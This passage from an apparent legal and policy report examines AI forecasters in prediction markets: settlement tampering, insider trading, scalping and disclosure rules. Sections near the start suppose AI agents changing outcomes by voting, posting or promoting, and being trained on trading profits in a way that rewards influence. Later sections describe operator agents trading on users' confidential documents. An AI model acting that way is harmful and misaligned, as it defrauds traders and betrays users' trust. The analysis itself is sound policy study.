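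In both cases, the false record had to last only until the contract settled. Long shots offer the best return on this kind of tampering. At 5 cents each, 10,000 contracts cost $500 and pay $10,000 if the false record lasts until settlement. A contract would be much harder to manipulate if it settled on the average of several instruments, or if it allowed a few days for corrections before settling.

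Kalshi's Rule 5.17(y) bars people who work for a contract's source, or are affiliated with it, from trading that contract. This would cover a think tank employee who draws the map used to settle a contract, but not an outsider who heats a weather sensor with a hair dryer. The rule against trading on events one can influence would cover the outsider. CFTC staff have also put some responsibility on the exchanges. In Staff Letter 26-22, issued on July 24, 2026, they objected to template-style filings that cover many contracts at once. The news site Unchained reports that such filings make it hard for staff to tell whether an exchange has properly evaluated a contract's settlement method and data sources.

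### What an AI forecaster could do today

An AI company has the most direct control over the outcomes of contracts about its own products. For example, a lab can influence Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model because it decides when to release a model and which version to submit to the rankings. If a contract depended on what a chatbot will say, or on what probability a forecasting site will show on Friday, the operator of the chatbot or site would have complete control over the outcome. It could publish the winning answer without saying anything false about the world.

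Such a contract would resemble a mention market, but the September advisory concerns the words and conduct of people, so an exchange might argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Core Principle 3 applies whether a person or a program settles the outcome. The advisory's question about outside pressure would be especially hard to answer, because anyone with access to a chatbot can try thousands of prompts, which is easier than getting a politician to say a particular word. The exchange could reduce the problem by fixing the prompt, the model version and the time in advance, but the operator could still change the answer.

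An agent that can act online can influence many other small events. It could sign up supporters for a petition, promote a video whose view count settles a contract, or vote in an online poll. Each action takes almost no time or money, and an agent can search thousands of contracts for ones whose outcomes it could easily change. Kalshi's rule forbids trading on such contracts, however small the influence. Read literally, the rule would also stop every voter from trading on an election and any forecaster with readers from trading on a bank's survival. Kalshi offers election contracts to the public, so it evidently doesn't apply the rule that strictly, but the text doesn't specify how many readers a dual-role operator can have before the rule bars it from trading.

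The performative route, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, is probably the weakest for now. An AI forecast can't change the weather, and it has little chance of changing an interest-rate decision. AI forecasts will have more influence if more people, or more AI assistants acting for them, consult the same few forecasts before deciding where to put their money.

An agent could also learn to influence outcomes without anyone intending it, depending on how its developer trains it. Training on questions that have already been resolved doesn't reward influence, because new forecasts can't change those outcomes. If the developer trains the agent on live questions while publishing its forecasts, the Brier score slightly rewards forecasts that make events more predictable. Training on profits from live trading would reward influence much more strongly, especially if the agent can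 also post, vote or send messages.

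## Trading before publication and on confidential information

An agent can profit without influencing anything by trading on information that other traders don't have yet. Its own unpublished forecast may be such information. In the earlier example, an honest forecast of 50% moved a 40-cent contract to 45 cents, so anyone who knew the forecast in advance could have bought at 40 and made 5 cents a contract. This resembles insider trading, and whether it is illegal depends mainly on whose information it was and what the trader had promised them.

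### Why derivatives law tolerates private information

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that US securities law recognizes two kinds of insider trading. Under the classical theory, a company's executives owe a duty to its shareholders and may not trade its shares on its confidential information. Under the misappropriation theory, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on information entrusted to them.

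Derivatives law has the second theory but no general version of the first. A farmer who expects a big harvest may sell grain futures before anyone else knows about it. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) uses this example to show that trading on private knowledge is how derivatives markets are supposed to work. Former CFTC Commissioner Caroline Pham has argued that importing securities-law ideas into them is a mistake.

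Rule 180.1 doesn't mention insider trading, but the CFTC treats some trading on confidential information as a kind of fraud. The agency's February 2026 advisory on prediction markets cites parts (a)(1) and (a)(3) of the rule for this, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). In a typical case, the agency has to show that

- the information was confidential and mattered to the price;
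- the trader owed its source a duty of trust and confidence;
- the trader breached that duty by obtaining or using the information deceptively, and did so intentionally or recklessly;
- the trade involved a product the rule covers, such as a swap or a futures contract.

Under part (b) of the rule, traders needn't disclose private information just because it might move the price. They must disclose it only if something they have said would be misleading without it.

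Contracts about a single company may fall under the stricter securities rules. The law firm Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission generally regulates swaps based on a single security or issuer. Jay Clayton, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, warned that a contract that pays out if a share price falls below a set level could be such a swap. An agent that trades contracts on both interest rates and share prices may therefore need two sets of rules.

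### The operator's own forecast

An operator that buys contracts at ten o'clock and publishes its forecast at noon is trading on its own research. The forecast is confidential and may well move the price, but nobody entrusted it to the operator, so using it breaches no one's trust. Trading on it is normally lawful under Rule 180.1, as it is for the farmer.

The freedom to trade on a forecast before publishing it has limits. If the operator has told subscribers that the agent never trades before they see a forecast, trading first makes that statement false. Whether the operator should disclose the position when it publishes the forecast is a separate question. The source of the agent's information also matters. If the agent based its forecast on a stolen draft of a government report, the operator probably can't defend the trade by calling the forecast its own work.

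### An employee who trades first

The Supreme Court considered a very similar situation in Carpenter v. United States (1987). R. Foster Winans co-wrote a Wall Street Journal column whose comments on companies often moved their share prices. Winans told two stockbrokers what the column would say, and trades made before publication earned about $690,000 in four months. The information was valuable because the Journal was about to publish it, even though the columns contained no secrets from inside the companies.

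Under the Journal's policy, the column's contents were its confidential property until they were published. The Court unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud because Winans had used that property for profit while pretending to protect it. The justices split 4–4 on the securities charges, which left those convictions in place without setting a precedent. The Court accepted the misappropriation theory ten years later, in United States v. O'Hagan.

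An employee who buys contracts just before their company publishes a forecast is in much the same position as Winans. The appeals court in Carpenter suggested that the Journal might have been free to trade ahead of its column, though the court thought a reputable newspaper was unlikely to risk its reputation that way. A trade that can be a crime for a forecasting company's employees can therefore be lawful for the company.

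The case against the employee is weaker if the company has no confidentiality policy. It may fail if the employee tells the company about the trade in advance, because the misappropriation theory requires that the trader deceived the source of the information.

### What a user tells the agent

Suppose a speechwriter asks an AI assistant to polish a speech, and the company that runs the assistant also runs a trading agent. The agent sees the draft and buys contracts on which words the speaker will use. If the company promised to keep users' documents confidential, the trade looks like misappropriation, with the speechwriter or their employer as the source of the information. The promise might be in the terms of service, a business contract or a privacy setting.

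Without a promise, the answer is less clear. Dubach cites an analysis by Daniel Barabander of the investment firm Variant, who points out that someone who overhears bankers discussing a deal in a restaurant generally commits no crime by trading on it. A company whose terms openly allowed it to trade on users' messages could say that it deceived nobody. But the speechwriter may have had no right to share the draft, and a company that knew this would be in a weaker position than someone who overheard the bankers.

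A promise not to disclose information may also limit trading on it. In the criminal case against Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier accused of betting on a secret military raid, the defense wanted to argue that he had kept his nondisclosure agreements because he never told anyone about the raid. Judge Margaret Garnett ruled that his lawyers can't present this to the jury as a defense to insider trading, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). She left open what might happen if he testifies. This is one trial judge's ruling, but it suggests that an AI company couldn't excuse trading on confidential information by saying that it never shared the information.

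It may also be hard to tell which information an agent used. Van Dyke's lawyers say the relevant facts were public, and an AI company could say the same about an agent that had read a thousand news stories as well as one confidential file. The company could test this by rerunning the agent without the file. If the agent no longer made the trade, the public information probably wasn't enough to prompt it. But the test requires a saved copy of everything the agent read, and running the same model twice can give different answers.

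### A forecast that a client paid for

Who owns a commissioned forecast may depend on the contract. A company that sells the same forecast to hundreds of subscribers usually owns it, so trading before delivery is similar to trading before publication. If one client pays for exclusive use, the forecast is more like the client's confidential information, and trading on it first could breach the company's duty to the client.

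An agent that trades before delivering a forecast can harm a client who also plans to trade. Suppose the client intends to buy 10,000 contracts at 40 cents. If the agent buys first and pushes the price to 43 cents, the client pays $300 more, and the agent can sell to the client at a profit. Paying for a forecast may not by itself create a duty of trust and confidence, so a client who wants protection should have the contract forbid the agent from trading before delivery.

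### The White House teleprompter operator

Gabriel Perez operated the teleprompter for President Donald Trump and had advance access to his speeches. Between December 2025 and February 2026, he traded Kalshi contracts on which words a president would say (Renshaw, Reuters, 2026). Kalshi froze his account, which held more than $90,000 in profits, and later referred the case to the CFTC, according to CBS News.

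On August 28, 2026, the CFTC ordered Perez to repay $107,539.02 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty. The settlement also bans him from trading for three years. The CFTC said he acted in "breach of his duty of trust and confidence" (quoted in Orellana Hernandez, 2026, *Trump’s Former Teleprompter Operator Must Pay Fine After Gambling Scandal*). The agency reduced the penalty for what it called "exemplary cooperation", according to The Block's *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (2026).

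The case fits the misappropriation theory well. Perez learned the words through his job but didn't choose them, whereas Santos chose whether to attend the State of the Union. The penalty alone is a weak deterrent. Someone who would keep $107,539 if undetected and lose $65,000 if caught comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught is above 62%. Perez also left his job, which would be a much larger loss for most people, but an anonymous operator has no such job to lose.

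### The soldier and the definition of a swap

Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant, is the defendant in the first US insider-trading trial involving a prediction market. Jury selection began on December 7, 2026. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he spent about $33,934 on 13 Polymarket trades between December 27 and January 2 and made a profit of about $409,881. On those figures, he paid less than 8 cents for each dollar of payout. Inquisitr adds that he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete his account afterwards, which prosecutors describe as an attempt to hide his identity.

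Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to five charges, including commodities fraud and wire fraud. The CFTC has also sued him, in its first insider-trading case over event contracts, but that civil case is on hold.

In both cases, his lawyers argue that the contracts were bets, not swaps. The legal definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The CFTC says Maduro's removal was such an event, partly because it could have affected oil prices, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. The defense calls the trades "geopolitical bets" that the Commodity Exchange Act doesn't cover.

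The government's reading of "swap" is very broad, because almost any event has some economic consequence. In March 2026, a federal judge in Michigan held that Polymarket's event contracts were not swaps, in a dispute over state gambling laws (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). Prosecutors in the Van Dyke case reply that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and would count as swaps even under the test used by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). This argument is plausible because Venezuela produces oil, but it would be much harder to make about a contract on an awards show.

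Garnett refused to dismiss the case and left the question to the jury. Inquisitr reports that the answer could decide three of the five charges. An acquittal wouldn't bind other courts, and jurors don't normally explain their verdicts, so the trial may not settle the definition.

The outcome also matters to forecasting companies because, if many event contracts are not swaps, Rule 180.1 may not protect a client or employer whose information someone uses to trade those contracts. Prosecutors could still bring wire-fraud charges, as they did in Carpenter, because those charges don't depend on the kind of contract traded. But the CFTC can't bring criminal cases, so there might be fewer cases overall.

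### Staff of AI companies

Observers suspect that people with access to AI companies' secrets have made similar trades. Dubach describes a Polymarket wallet that placed 23 bets in December 2025 on Google's list of the year's top searches. It won 22 of them and made $1.15 million within a day. The same wallet had earlier made more than $150,000 from bets on when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. The company Compound AI used AI agents to search Polymarket's records and found accounts that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, including at least one that traded only in markets about OpenAI.

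This evidence is circumstantial. Winning 22 of 23 bets is striking, but someone looking through many thousands of wallets will find some extraordinary records that are due to luck. The trader might also have found the search rankings in public data. When Dubach wrote in early 2026, nobody had publicly identified the wallet's owner.

The number of employees who could trade on their employer's secrets has grown with the number of contracts. Katten found that contracts on one leading platform mentioned 36 S&P 500 companies in all of 2024 and 163 in the first quarter of 2026. In response, some companies have begun to list events that staff may not trade on, or to require approval before each trade.

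A forecasting company that kept a restricted list of contracts would have to be careful with the list itself. When a contract is added, staff who see the list can infer that a forecast is coming, though not which way the price will move. A ban on trading on any event the company might cover would avoid this problem, but it would also stop many harmless trades.

Kalshi's rules only partly overlap with the law on misappropriation. Kalshi bans people with any influence over an outcome from trading on it, even if they breach no duty and use no secret information, as Akin Gump points out. An engineer who helps decide when an AI model is ready can't trade in a market on its release date, even without knowing the date. A company lawyer who saw the date in a colleague's calendar may have no influence over it, but trading on that information would probably be misappropriation. A rule for AI companies'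 staff would need to cover both people.

According to Dubach, Polymarket's international venue was more permissive in early 2026, when its terms of service didn't specifically mention insider trading. ABC News reports that Polymarket has increased its monitoring of suspicious trades since Van Dyke's arrest.

### Does insider trading make prices more accurate?

Some supporters of prediction markets think insiders should be free to trade, because a market meant to forecast should attract the people who know the most. An insider who buys a contract at 10 cents when it is certain to pay $1 moves the price in the right direction, and everyone who reads the price learns something. Bossaerts and colleagues' finding that markets with informed traders forecast better gives this argument some support, although traders can be informed without breaking a promise.

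The main economic reply is that insiders drive other traders away. A market maker posts offers to buy and sell without knowing who will accept them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, a share α of incoming traders already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. When someone buys, the chance that the event will happen rises to (1 + α)/2, because insiders buy only when it will. To break even, the market maker must sell at that price and, by the same reasoning, buy at (1 − α)/2.

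If 10% of traders are insiders, the market maker sells a contract worth 50 cents on average for 55 cents and buys it for 45. The extra 5 cents that an ordinary buyer pays covers the market maker's losses to insiders. If half of the ordinary traders leave because of this, insiders make up 18% of those who remain, and the prices move to 59 and 41 cents. More ordinary traders may then leave. Dubach compares this to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers' fear of bad cars drives out sellers of good ones. The economist Eric Zitzewitz says that prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

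So far, there is little sign of such an exodus. Trading grew enormously in 2026 despite the publicity about insiders. But most of that growth was in sports, while the best-known insider cases involved politics, war and technology companies. Those markets are smaller, so one insider could account for a large share of the trading.

If market makers' losses were the whole problem, exchanges should also ban skilled AI agents, because a market maker loses money to an excellent forecaster just as it does to someone trading on stolen information. But a forecaster's research produces information that might not otherwise exist, whereas an insider usually just reveals a little earlier something that was going to become public anyway.

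Insiders' trades may not even reveal the information much earlier, because insiders make more money if the price stays wrong while they buy. In May 2023, users of the play-money site Manifold traded on whether a prominent statement about the risks of AI would appear by the end of the month. Several traders knew that it would, and some of them agreed not to push the price above 55% so that they could keep buying at a low price. Insiders and others also filled the comments with jokes that made the high price look like a prank. The price was only 59% when the statement went online. Attentive users could tell from the market that something was coming, but the price was far less accurate than the best-informed traders could have made it.

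An accurate price can be harmful. A sudden jump in the odds of a military raid could warn its target. In February 2026, Israeli authorities indicted two people for allegedly using classified intelligence to bet on Israel's strikes on Iran, and called the bets a real security risk. The organizers of the AI statement had a similar but less serious worry that a leak could spoil the launch, so they asked the creator of the market to delete it.

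The financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Dubach cites, argues that insider trading is wrong because it is theft, not because it is unfair to other traders. This view fits the law better than the economic argument does, and it explains why an operator may trade on its own forecast but not on its client's secrets. Trading on secrets also does harm that market prices don't show, because organizations will share information with fewer people if people can profit by betraying confidences. Clients who suspect that an AI agent trades on what they tell it will tell it less, and its forecasts for them will get worse.

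## What people who publish forecasts must disclose when they trade

An operator can usually trade on its own forecast before publishing it, but may still have to tell readers about the trade. Lawmakers wrote existing disclosure duties for stock advisers, brokerage analysts and futures newsletters. Whether any of them applies to a forecast of an election or a football game depends on who publishes the forecast, who pays for it and what kind of contract it concerns.

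### Scalping by an honest adviser

The leading case on scalping is SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau (1963). The company mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, it bought a stock, recommended it for long-term investment, and sold its own shares at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, asked a court to order the company to disclose them.

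Two lower courts refused, because the SEC had not shown that the company meant to harm its clients or that the clients had lost money. Nobody had proved that the reports contained false figures or that the advice was unsound. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that secretly trading on the effect of one's own recommendation operates as a fraud on clients under the Investment Advisers Act, even if the adviser sincerely believes the advice. An adviser who profits from a quick price rise may start, perhaps without noticing, to favor stocks likely to rise quickly instead of stocks likely to do well for years. Clients need to know about the trades to judge whether the adviser is serving "two masters".

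The SEC wanted the company to disclose purchases made shortly before a recommendation and any plan to sell shortly afterwards. It was not asking the company to stop trading or to reveal everything it owned. The agent that holds 10,000 contracts, publishes its true belief of 50% and sells at 45 cents makes a $500 profit. An investment adviser who did the same with shares would have to tell clients about it, even though the forecast was honest.

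Authors who are not advisers under the Advisers Act can still violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. In Zweig v. Hearst Corp. (1979), a federal appeals court held that a newspaper columnist who bought a company's shares at a discount and then praised the company in print should have told readers about the shares and the plan to sell them. Later Supreme Court decisions tied the duty to disclose more closely to relationships of trust, so it is less certain that a columnist would owe readers that disclosure today.

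### What brokerage analysts may not do

Analysts at brokerage firms work under stricter rules. The SEC's Regulation AC requires them to certify in each research report that it accurately reflects their personal views (*r* = *q* in the pricing model's notation) and to state whether any of their pay depends on the recommendation.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires disclosure and also limits trading. Under its Rule 2241, a firm's reports on shares must disclose whether the analyst or anyone in the analyst's household has a financial interest in the company. Analysts also may not trade against their own latest recommendation, except in cases such as a sudden change in their finances. Rule 5280 forbids the firm from adjusting its own holdings based on what it knows about an unpublished report.

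These rules would block most of the schemes in the model if they applied to a dual-role agent. An agent that values a contract at 62.5 cents and then sells it for 51 cents is trading against its recommendation. An operator that buys an hour before it publishes its forecast is trading ahead of its research. But the rules cover research on securities by brokers and people associated with them. Regulation AC also excludes news publishers that don't have to register as brokers or advisers. A forecasting company that isn't a broker can therefore publish a probability for a rate cut without any of these restrictions.

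### Andrew Left and the word "may"

Andrew Left, who published stock commentary as Citron Research, wasn't a brokerage analyst either. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him of one count of running a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts his profits at at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023. Left often built positions just before publishing, using options that expired the same day, and placed orders to close them at prices far from the targets he gave the public.

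In November 2018, for example, Left bought call options on the chipmaker Nvidia that expired three days later. He then tweeted that Citron was buying the stock and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Nvidia was trading at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, with the price at $150 to $151, Left sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The stock was back at $144 the next day. In the model's terms, the price had moved about a third of the way to Left's target when he sold. Other news may have contributed, but an agent that buys, publishes an exaggerated forecast and then sells would follow the same sequence.

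*Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the government did not need to show that Left's research was false, and that some of the companies he attacked later faced fraud investigations. According to Fenwick, this was the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on trading rather than on false research. Anders, Flodr and Holt of the law firm Wachtell similarly conclude that the government may treat misstatements about an investor's own trades, incentives and independence as securities fraud.

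Left's disclaimer told readers that he might trade at any time. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* quotes Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, as saying that prosecutors argued Left said "may" when he knew that he would. The legal theory is that a half-truth misleads because of what it leaves out. Someone who tweets "Citron buys" while preparing to sell leaves out the planned sale, which is the most useful information for readers.

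Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, thinks the judge gave the jury the wrong test. The half-truth instruction seems to come from the Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision, which concerned the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public. Citron filed no such document and, Block argues, owed its Twitter followers no fiduciary duty. This is a reasonable ground for appeal, although Rule 10b-5 has its own half-truth clause, which doesn't depend on a filing. Left told Semafor (*Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*) that people don't understand how important the case is to free speech. In late August, he was planning to appeal after his sentencing, which the judge had set for August 31. The SEC has brought a parallel civil case against Left and Citron, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. short seller convicted*.

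Other short sellers have already changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of the stock just before publishing and would buy a large amount back just afterwards. Such a warning probably offers some legal protection, but it is less useful to readers, who see the same sentence on every report and can't tell whether the position is small or huge.

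### The European rule

Article 12(2)(d) of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation treats scalping as market manipulation. It covers anyone who takes a position in a financial instrument, voices an opinion about it in traditional or electronic media, and profits from the effect on the price without having disclosed the conflict when giving the opinion. The rule applies even if the opinion is not false and the author is not an adviser. Article 20 requires anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. Under the detailed rules for professional producers, these interests include a net position larger than 0.5% of the company's share capital. That threshold cannot be applied to event contracts, which have no share capital.

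Article 12 would cover an AI operator that secretly scalped a European share, but it probably doesn't cover most event contracts. The regulation applies to financial instruments that trade on EU venues, and to others whose value depends on those instruments or affects them. The EU's list of financial instruments includes certain cash-settled derivatives on inflation, other official economic statistics and the weather. A contract on eurozone inflation could therefore be covered if an EU venue listed it. A contract listed elsewhere on whether a German company's share price will pass €100 could perhaps be covered too.

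The list doesn't name elections or games, though one could argue that contracts on them fit its final category, which covers other derivatives that resemble the named ones. But European authorities have often treated these contracts as betting, and gambling regulators in France and Romania have acted against Polymarket on that basis. So the provision that best describes scalping by a forecaster rarely applies to the contracts the forecaster would trade.

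### When a forecaster is a commodity trading advisor

For event contracts in the US, the closest equivalent to an investment adviser is a commodity trading advisor. The Federal Register's *Registration and Compliance Requirements for Commodity Pool Operators* (2019) quotes the statutory definition, which covers anyone who, "for compensation or profit", is in the business of advising others on the value of commodity interests or whether to trade them, including through publications and electronic media. Commodity interests include swaps, and the CFTC classifies event contracts as swaps.

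A probability is an opinion about a contract's value, so a company that sells forecasts of events listed on Kalshi could be a trading advisor even if it never tells anyone to buy or sell. A university team that earns nothing from its forecasts probably isn't one. An operator that gives its forecasts away and makes money by trading on them is harder to classify, because "profit" could be read to include its trading gains.

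The definition excludes publishers whose trading advice is "solely incidental" to their business. This exclusion fits a newspaper that prints election odds better than a company whose main product is forecasts. Such a company would be more likely to rely on Rule 4.14(a)(9), which the CFTC adopted in March 2000 and explained in the CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000). A trading advisor doesn't have to register under this rule if it meets two conditions:

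- it does not direct clients' accounts, meaning that it has no authority to place trades without the client's specific approval;
- it does not base its advice on, or tailor it to, the positions or other circumstances of particular clients.

A later Federal Register (2007) document indicates that advisors don't need to file a notice to use the exemption, so the CFTC may not know which forecasters rely on it.

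The CFTC wrote the rule for newsletters, recorded phone lines and early websites, but some of its reasoning also applies to chatbots. It declined one commenter's request to protect interactive websites explicitly, because the exemption depends on the kind of advice, not on how it reaches the client. A chatbot that tells every user that a rate cut has a 62.5% chance could therefore qualify. A chatbot that looks at a user's holdings and suggests selling half is giving tailored advice, which isn't exempt even if a group of users in similar situations gets the same answer. An agent with general permission to trade a customer's account would fail the first condition.

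Exempt advisors don't have to follow the CFTC's record-keeping rules, but Section 4o of the Commodity Exchange Act still forbids them to defraud clients. They also may not advertise deceptively. If they advertise simulated results, such as how an AI model would have traded last year's contracts, they must explain the limitations of those results.

Section 4o doesn't mention scalping or specify what an advisor must disclose. Its wording closely follows the part of the Investment Advisers Act that the Supreme Court interpreted in Capital Gains, so a court could well require a paid forecaster to tell subscribers about trades around its forecasts. But the Court in Capital Gains relied heavily on the special trust between investment advisers and clients. Someone who pays $20 a month for the same probabilities as every other subscriber may not have that kind of relationship with the publisher.

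### Free speech

The exemption for standardized advice exists because courts had begun to object to licensing publishers. In the most important case, Lowe v. SEC (1985), the SEC tried to stop Christopher Lowe from continuing to publish investment newsletters after it had revoked his firm's registration because of his criminal convictions. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. It read the Investment Advisers Act to exclude genuine publications that give impersonal advice to the general public on a regular schedule, and so avoided deciding whether the First Amendment protected them.

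Three justices would have decided the constitutional question. Justice Byron White distinguished professionals who exercise judgment for a particular client from people who speak to the public, and said the government may license the professionals. Two district courts applied this distinction to commodity advice in 1999. In Taucher v. Born, a court in Washington, D.C., held that requiring publishers of standardized advice to register was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). The plaintiffs had no control over clients' accounts and sent every client the same information. A court in Illinois reached the same conclusion in a case brought by the publisher Commodity Trend Service.

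The CFTC never conceded the constitutional point. It said it adopted the exemption because the litigation was expensive and sometimes interfered with prosecuting fraud. Both district courts had left its power over fraud intact. In 2000, the federal appeals court in Chicago also held that Section 4o could apply to Commodity Trend Service even though its advice was impersonal.

These cases leave the law on scalping newsletters somewhat unclear. Capital Gains sent the same report to all 5,000 of its subscribers, so after Lowe the publisher of a similar report might claim that the Advisers Act doesn't cover it. But the exclusion is for disinterested publications, and the Court in Lowe noted that nothing suggested the newsletters touted securities in which their publisher had an interest. A scalper would have trouble claiming to be disinterested. In 2000, a federal judge in Chicago allowed the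 SEC to pursue a scalping case under the Advisers Act against Yun Soo Oh Park, an online stock picker known as Tokyo Joe.

A rule requiring operators of AI forecasters to get a license before publishing probabilities would face a serious constitutional challenge. The operator is the publisher, so it could raise the challenge whether a person or a model produced the numbers. A ban on deceptive forecasts would be much easier to defend. A rule requiring operators to disclose their trading position with each forecast would be harder to defend than that ban but easier than the license requirement, because it compels speech but doesn't prevent any.

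### Undisclosed positions in the McAfee case

The CFTC can also use its general antifraud rule, which applies whether or not the publisher is an advisor. In March 2021, it sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee and a former employee, Jimmy Gale Watson, over what it called a "pump-and-dump" scheme in cryptocurrencies such as verge, reddcoin and dogecoin. The CFTC (2021) alleged that they looked for assets whose prices McAfee's promotion could move, secretly bought them, promoted them on social media as valuable long-term investments, and then sold as prices rose.

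This was the first manipulative scheme involving digital assets that the agency had charged. McAfee died three months later, and the case ended in July 2022 with a consent order against Watson and no ruling on how much a promoter must disclose. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Texas Man to Pay Over $290,000* (2022) announced the order, which required Watson to give up more than $146,000 in gains. The Block's *CFTC ends case against the deceased McAfee's pump-and-dump schemes* reports that the SEC had won a similar claim days earlier.

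The alleged deception in the McAfee case combined silence about a position with misleading statements. Calling an asset a long-term investment while planning to sell it within days misleads people in much the same way as Left's tweet about Nvidia. Santos also made public assurances that contradicted his trades. Such statements matter because the Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024) that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. The CFTC modeled Rule 180.1 on Rule 10b-5, so courts would probably read the matching part in the same way. Both rules also forbid fraudulent schemes in general, which gives regulators another argument against a scalper who stays silent about a position.

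### Newsrooms, banks and pollsters

Newsrooms have mostly responded to prediction markets by telling their staff not to trade. ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom, forbids its employees to bet on news events, even events they don't cover. The ban includes events it is unlikely to write about, such as the next French presidential election, because a reader who learned of one bet might wonder about others. Staff may still bet on sports where it is legal, as long as they don't cover the event, and may join a small office pool on the Oscars.

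ProPublica also describes the policies of two larger newsrooms. The New York Times forbids betting on the outcome of news events. NPR bars editorial employees from betting on news developments, anything else it might cover and "things NPR controls", such as who will appear at its Tiny Desk Concerts. The last ban addresses the same problem as the CFTC's advisory on mention markets, since NPR staff could know or decide the outcome.

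These rules restrict employees, but their employers can still have a financial interest in the markets. CNN, Fox News and the Associated Press have deals with Kalshi, and Dow Jones has one with Polymarket. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a wave of such partnerships since November 2025 that put live odds in publishers' broadcasts and on their websites. By the midterms, CNN, CNBC and Fox were using Kalshi's numbers as forecasts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi’s Tarek Mansour Wants to ‘Depolarize the Conversation’*. Tofel, in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, argues that a newsroom whose parent company has such a deal should always tell its audience how it benefits, for example from increased betting.

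A partnership with a prediction market creates a different bias from a trading position. A publisher paid for trading volume gains when the odds attract traders, whichever way they move, whereas the owner of 10,000 YES contracts gains only when the odds rise. Nate Silver, who publishes a well-known election model, became an adviser to Polymarket in 2024. Readers have reason to want that role disclosed, but knowing about it wouldn't tell them whether to adjust his forecasts up or down.

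Some Wall Street banks have copied the newsrooms' approach. Allwork.Space's *Wall Street Banks Crack Down On Employee Betting In Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs bars staff from event contracts on financial markets and political events that could create a real or apparent conflict of interest. A bank's economists publish forecasts of inflation and interest rates, so the rule comes close to banning forecasters from trading.

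Pollsters rely more on openness about methods. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's code, as revised in 2021, requires members to disclose who paid for a poll, who conducted it, how they chose the sample, what they asked, and when. The list doesn't include the pollster's own bets. This omission matters because an unpublished poll can be valuable to a trader, and a pollster who owns contracts has a reason to prefer one plausible weighting of the data to another.

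### Forecasting sites

Forecasting platforms' rules about bots mainly concern how a forecast is made. In Metaculus's bot contests, the program must forecast without a person adjusting its answers, and it must post its reasoning. These rules help researchers compare AI with people and leave a record that an auditor could use, but the record doesn't show whether the bot's maker owns contracts on the same question. Manifold lets bots trade through a public interface and allows people to trade in markets they created, even though the creator often decides how the market resolves. That is tolerable with play money, because a user who cheats gains little, but it would be a poor model for a real-money exchange.

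The rules and codes differ most in whether they require disclosure or prohibit trading.

| Rule or code | Whom it covers | What they must disclose | When | Does it ban trading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Advisers Act, under Capital Gains | Securities advisers | Trades around a recommendation, and plans to sell | With the recommendation | No |
| Regulation AC and FINRA rules | Brokers and their analysts | Sincerity of views, pay linked to them, and holdings | In the report | Partly: none ahead of a report or against it |
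| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Anyone voicing an opinion on a covered instrument | The conflict of interest | At the same time as the opinion | No |
| Section 4o of the Commodity Exchange Act | Commodity trading advisors, including exempt ones | No fixed list, but no fraud on clients | No fixed time | No |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Anyone | Facts needed to keep their statements from misleading | With the statement | No, apart from fraudulent trading |
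| ProPublica | All employees | Nothing about bets | Not applicable | Yes, on news events |
| NPR | Editorial employees | Nothing about bets | Not applicable | Yes, on news, other topics it might cover and things it controls |
| New York Times | Staff | Nothing about bets | Not applicable | Yes, on news events |
| Public opinion researchers' code | Members of the association | Sponsor and methods | With the results | Not addressed |
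| Metaculus bot contests | Makers of bots | The bot's reasoning | With the forecast | Not addressed |

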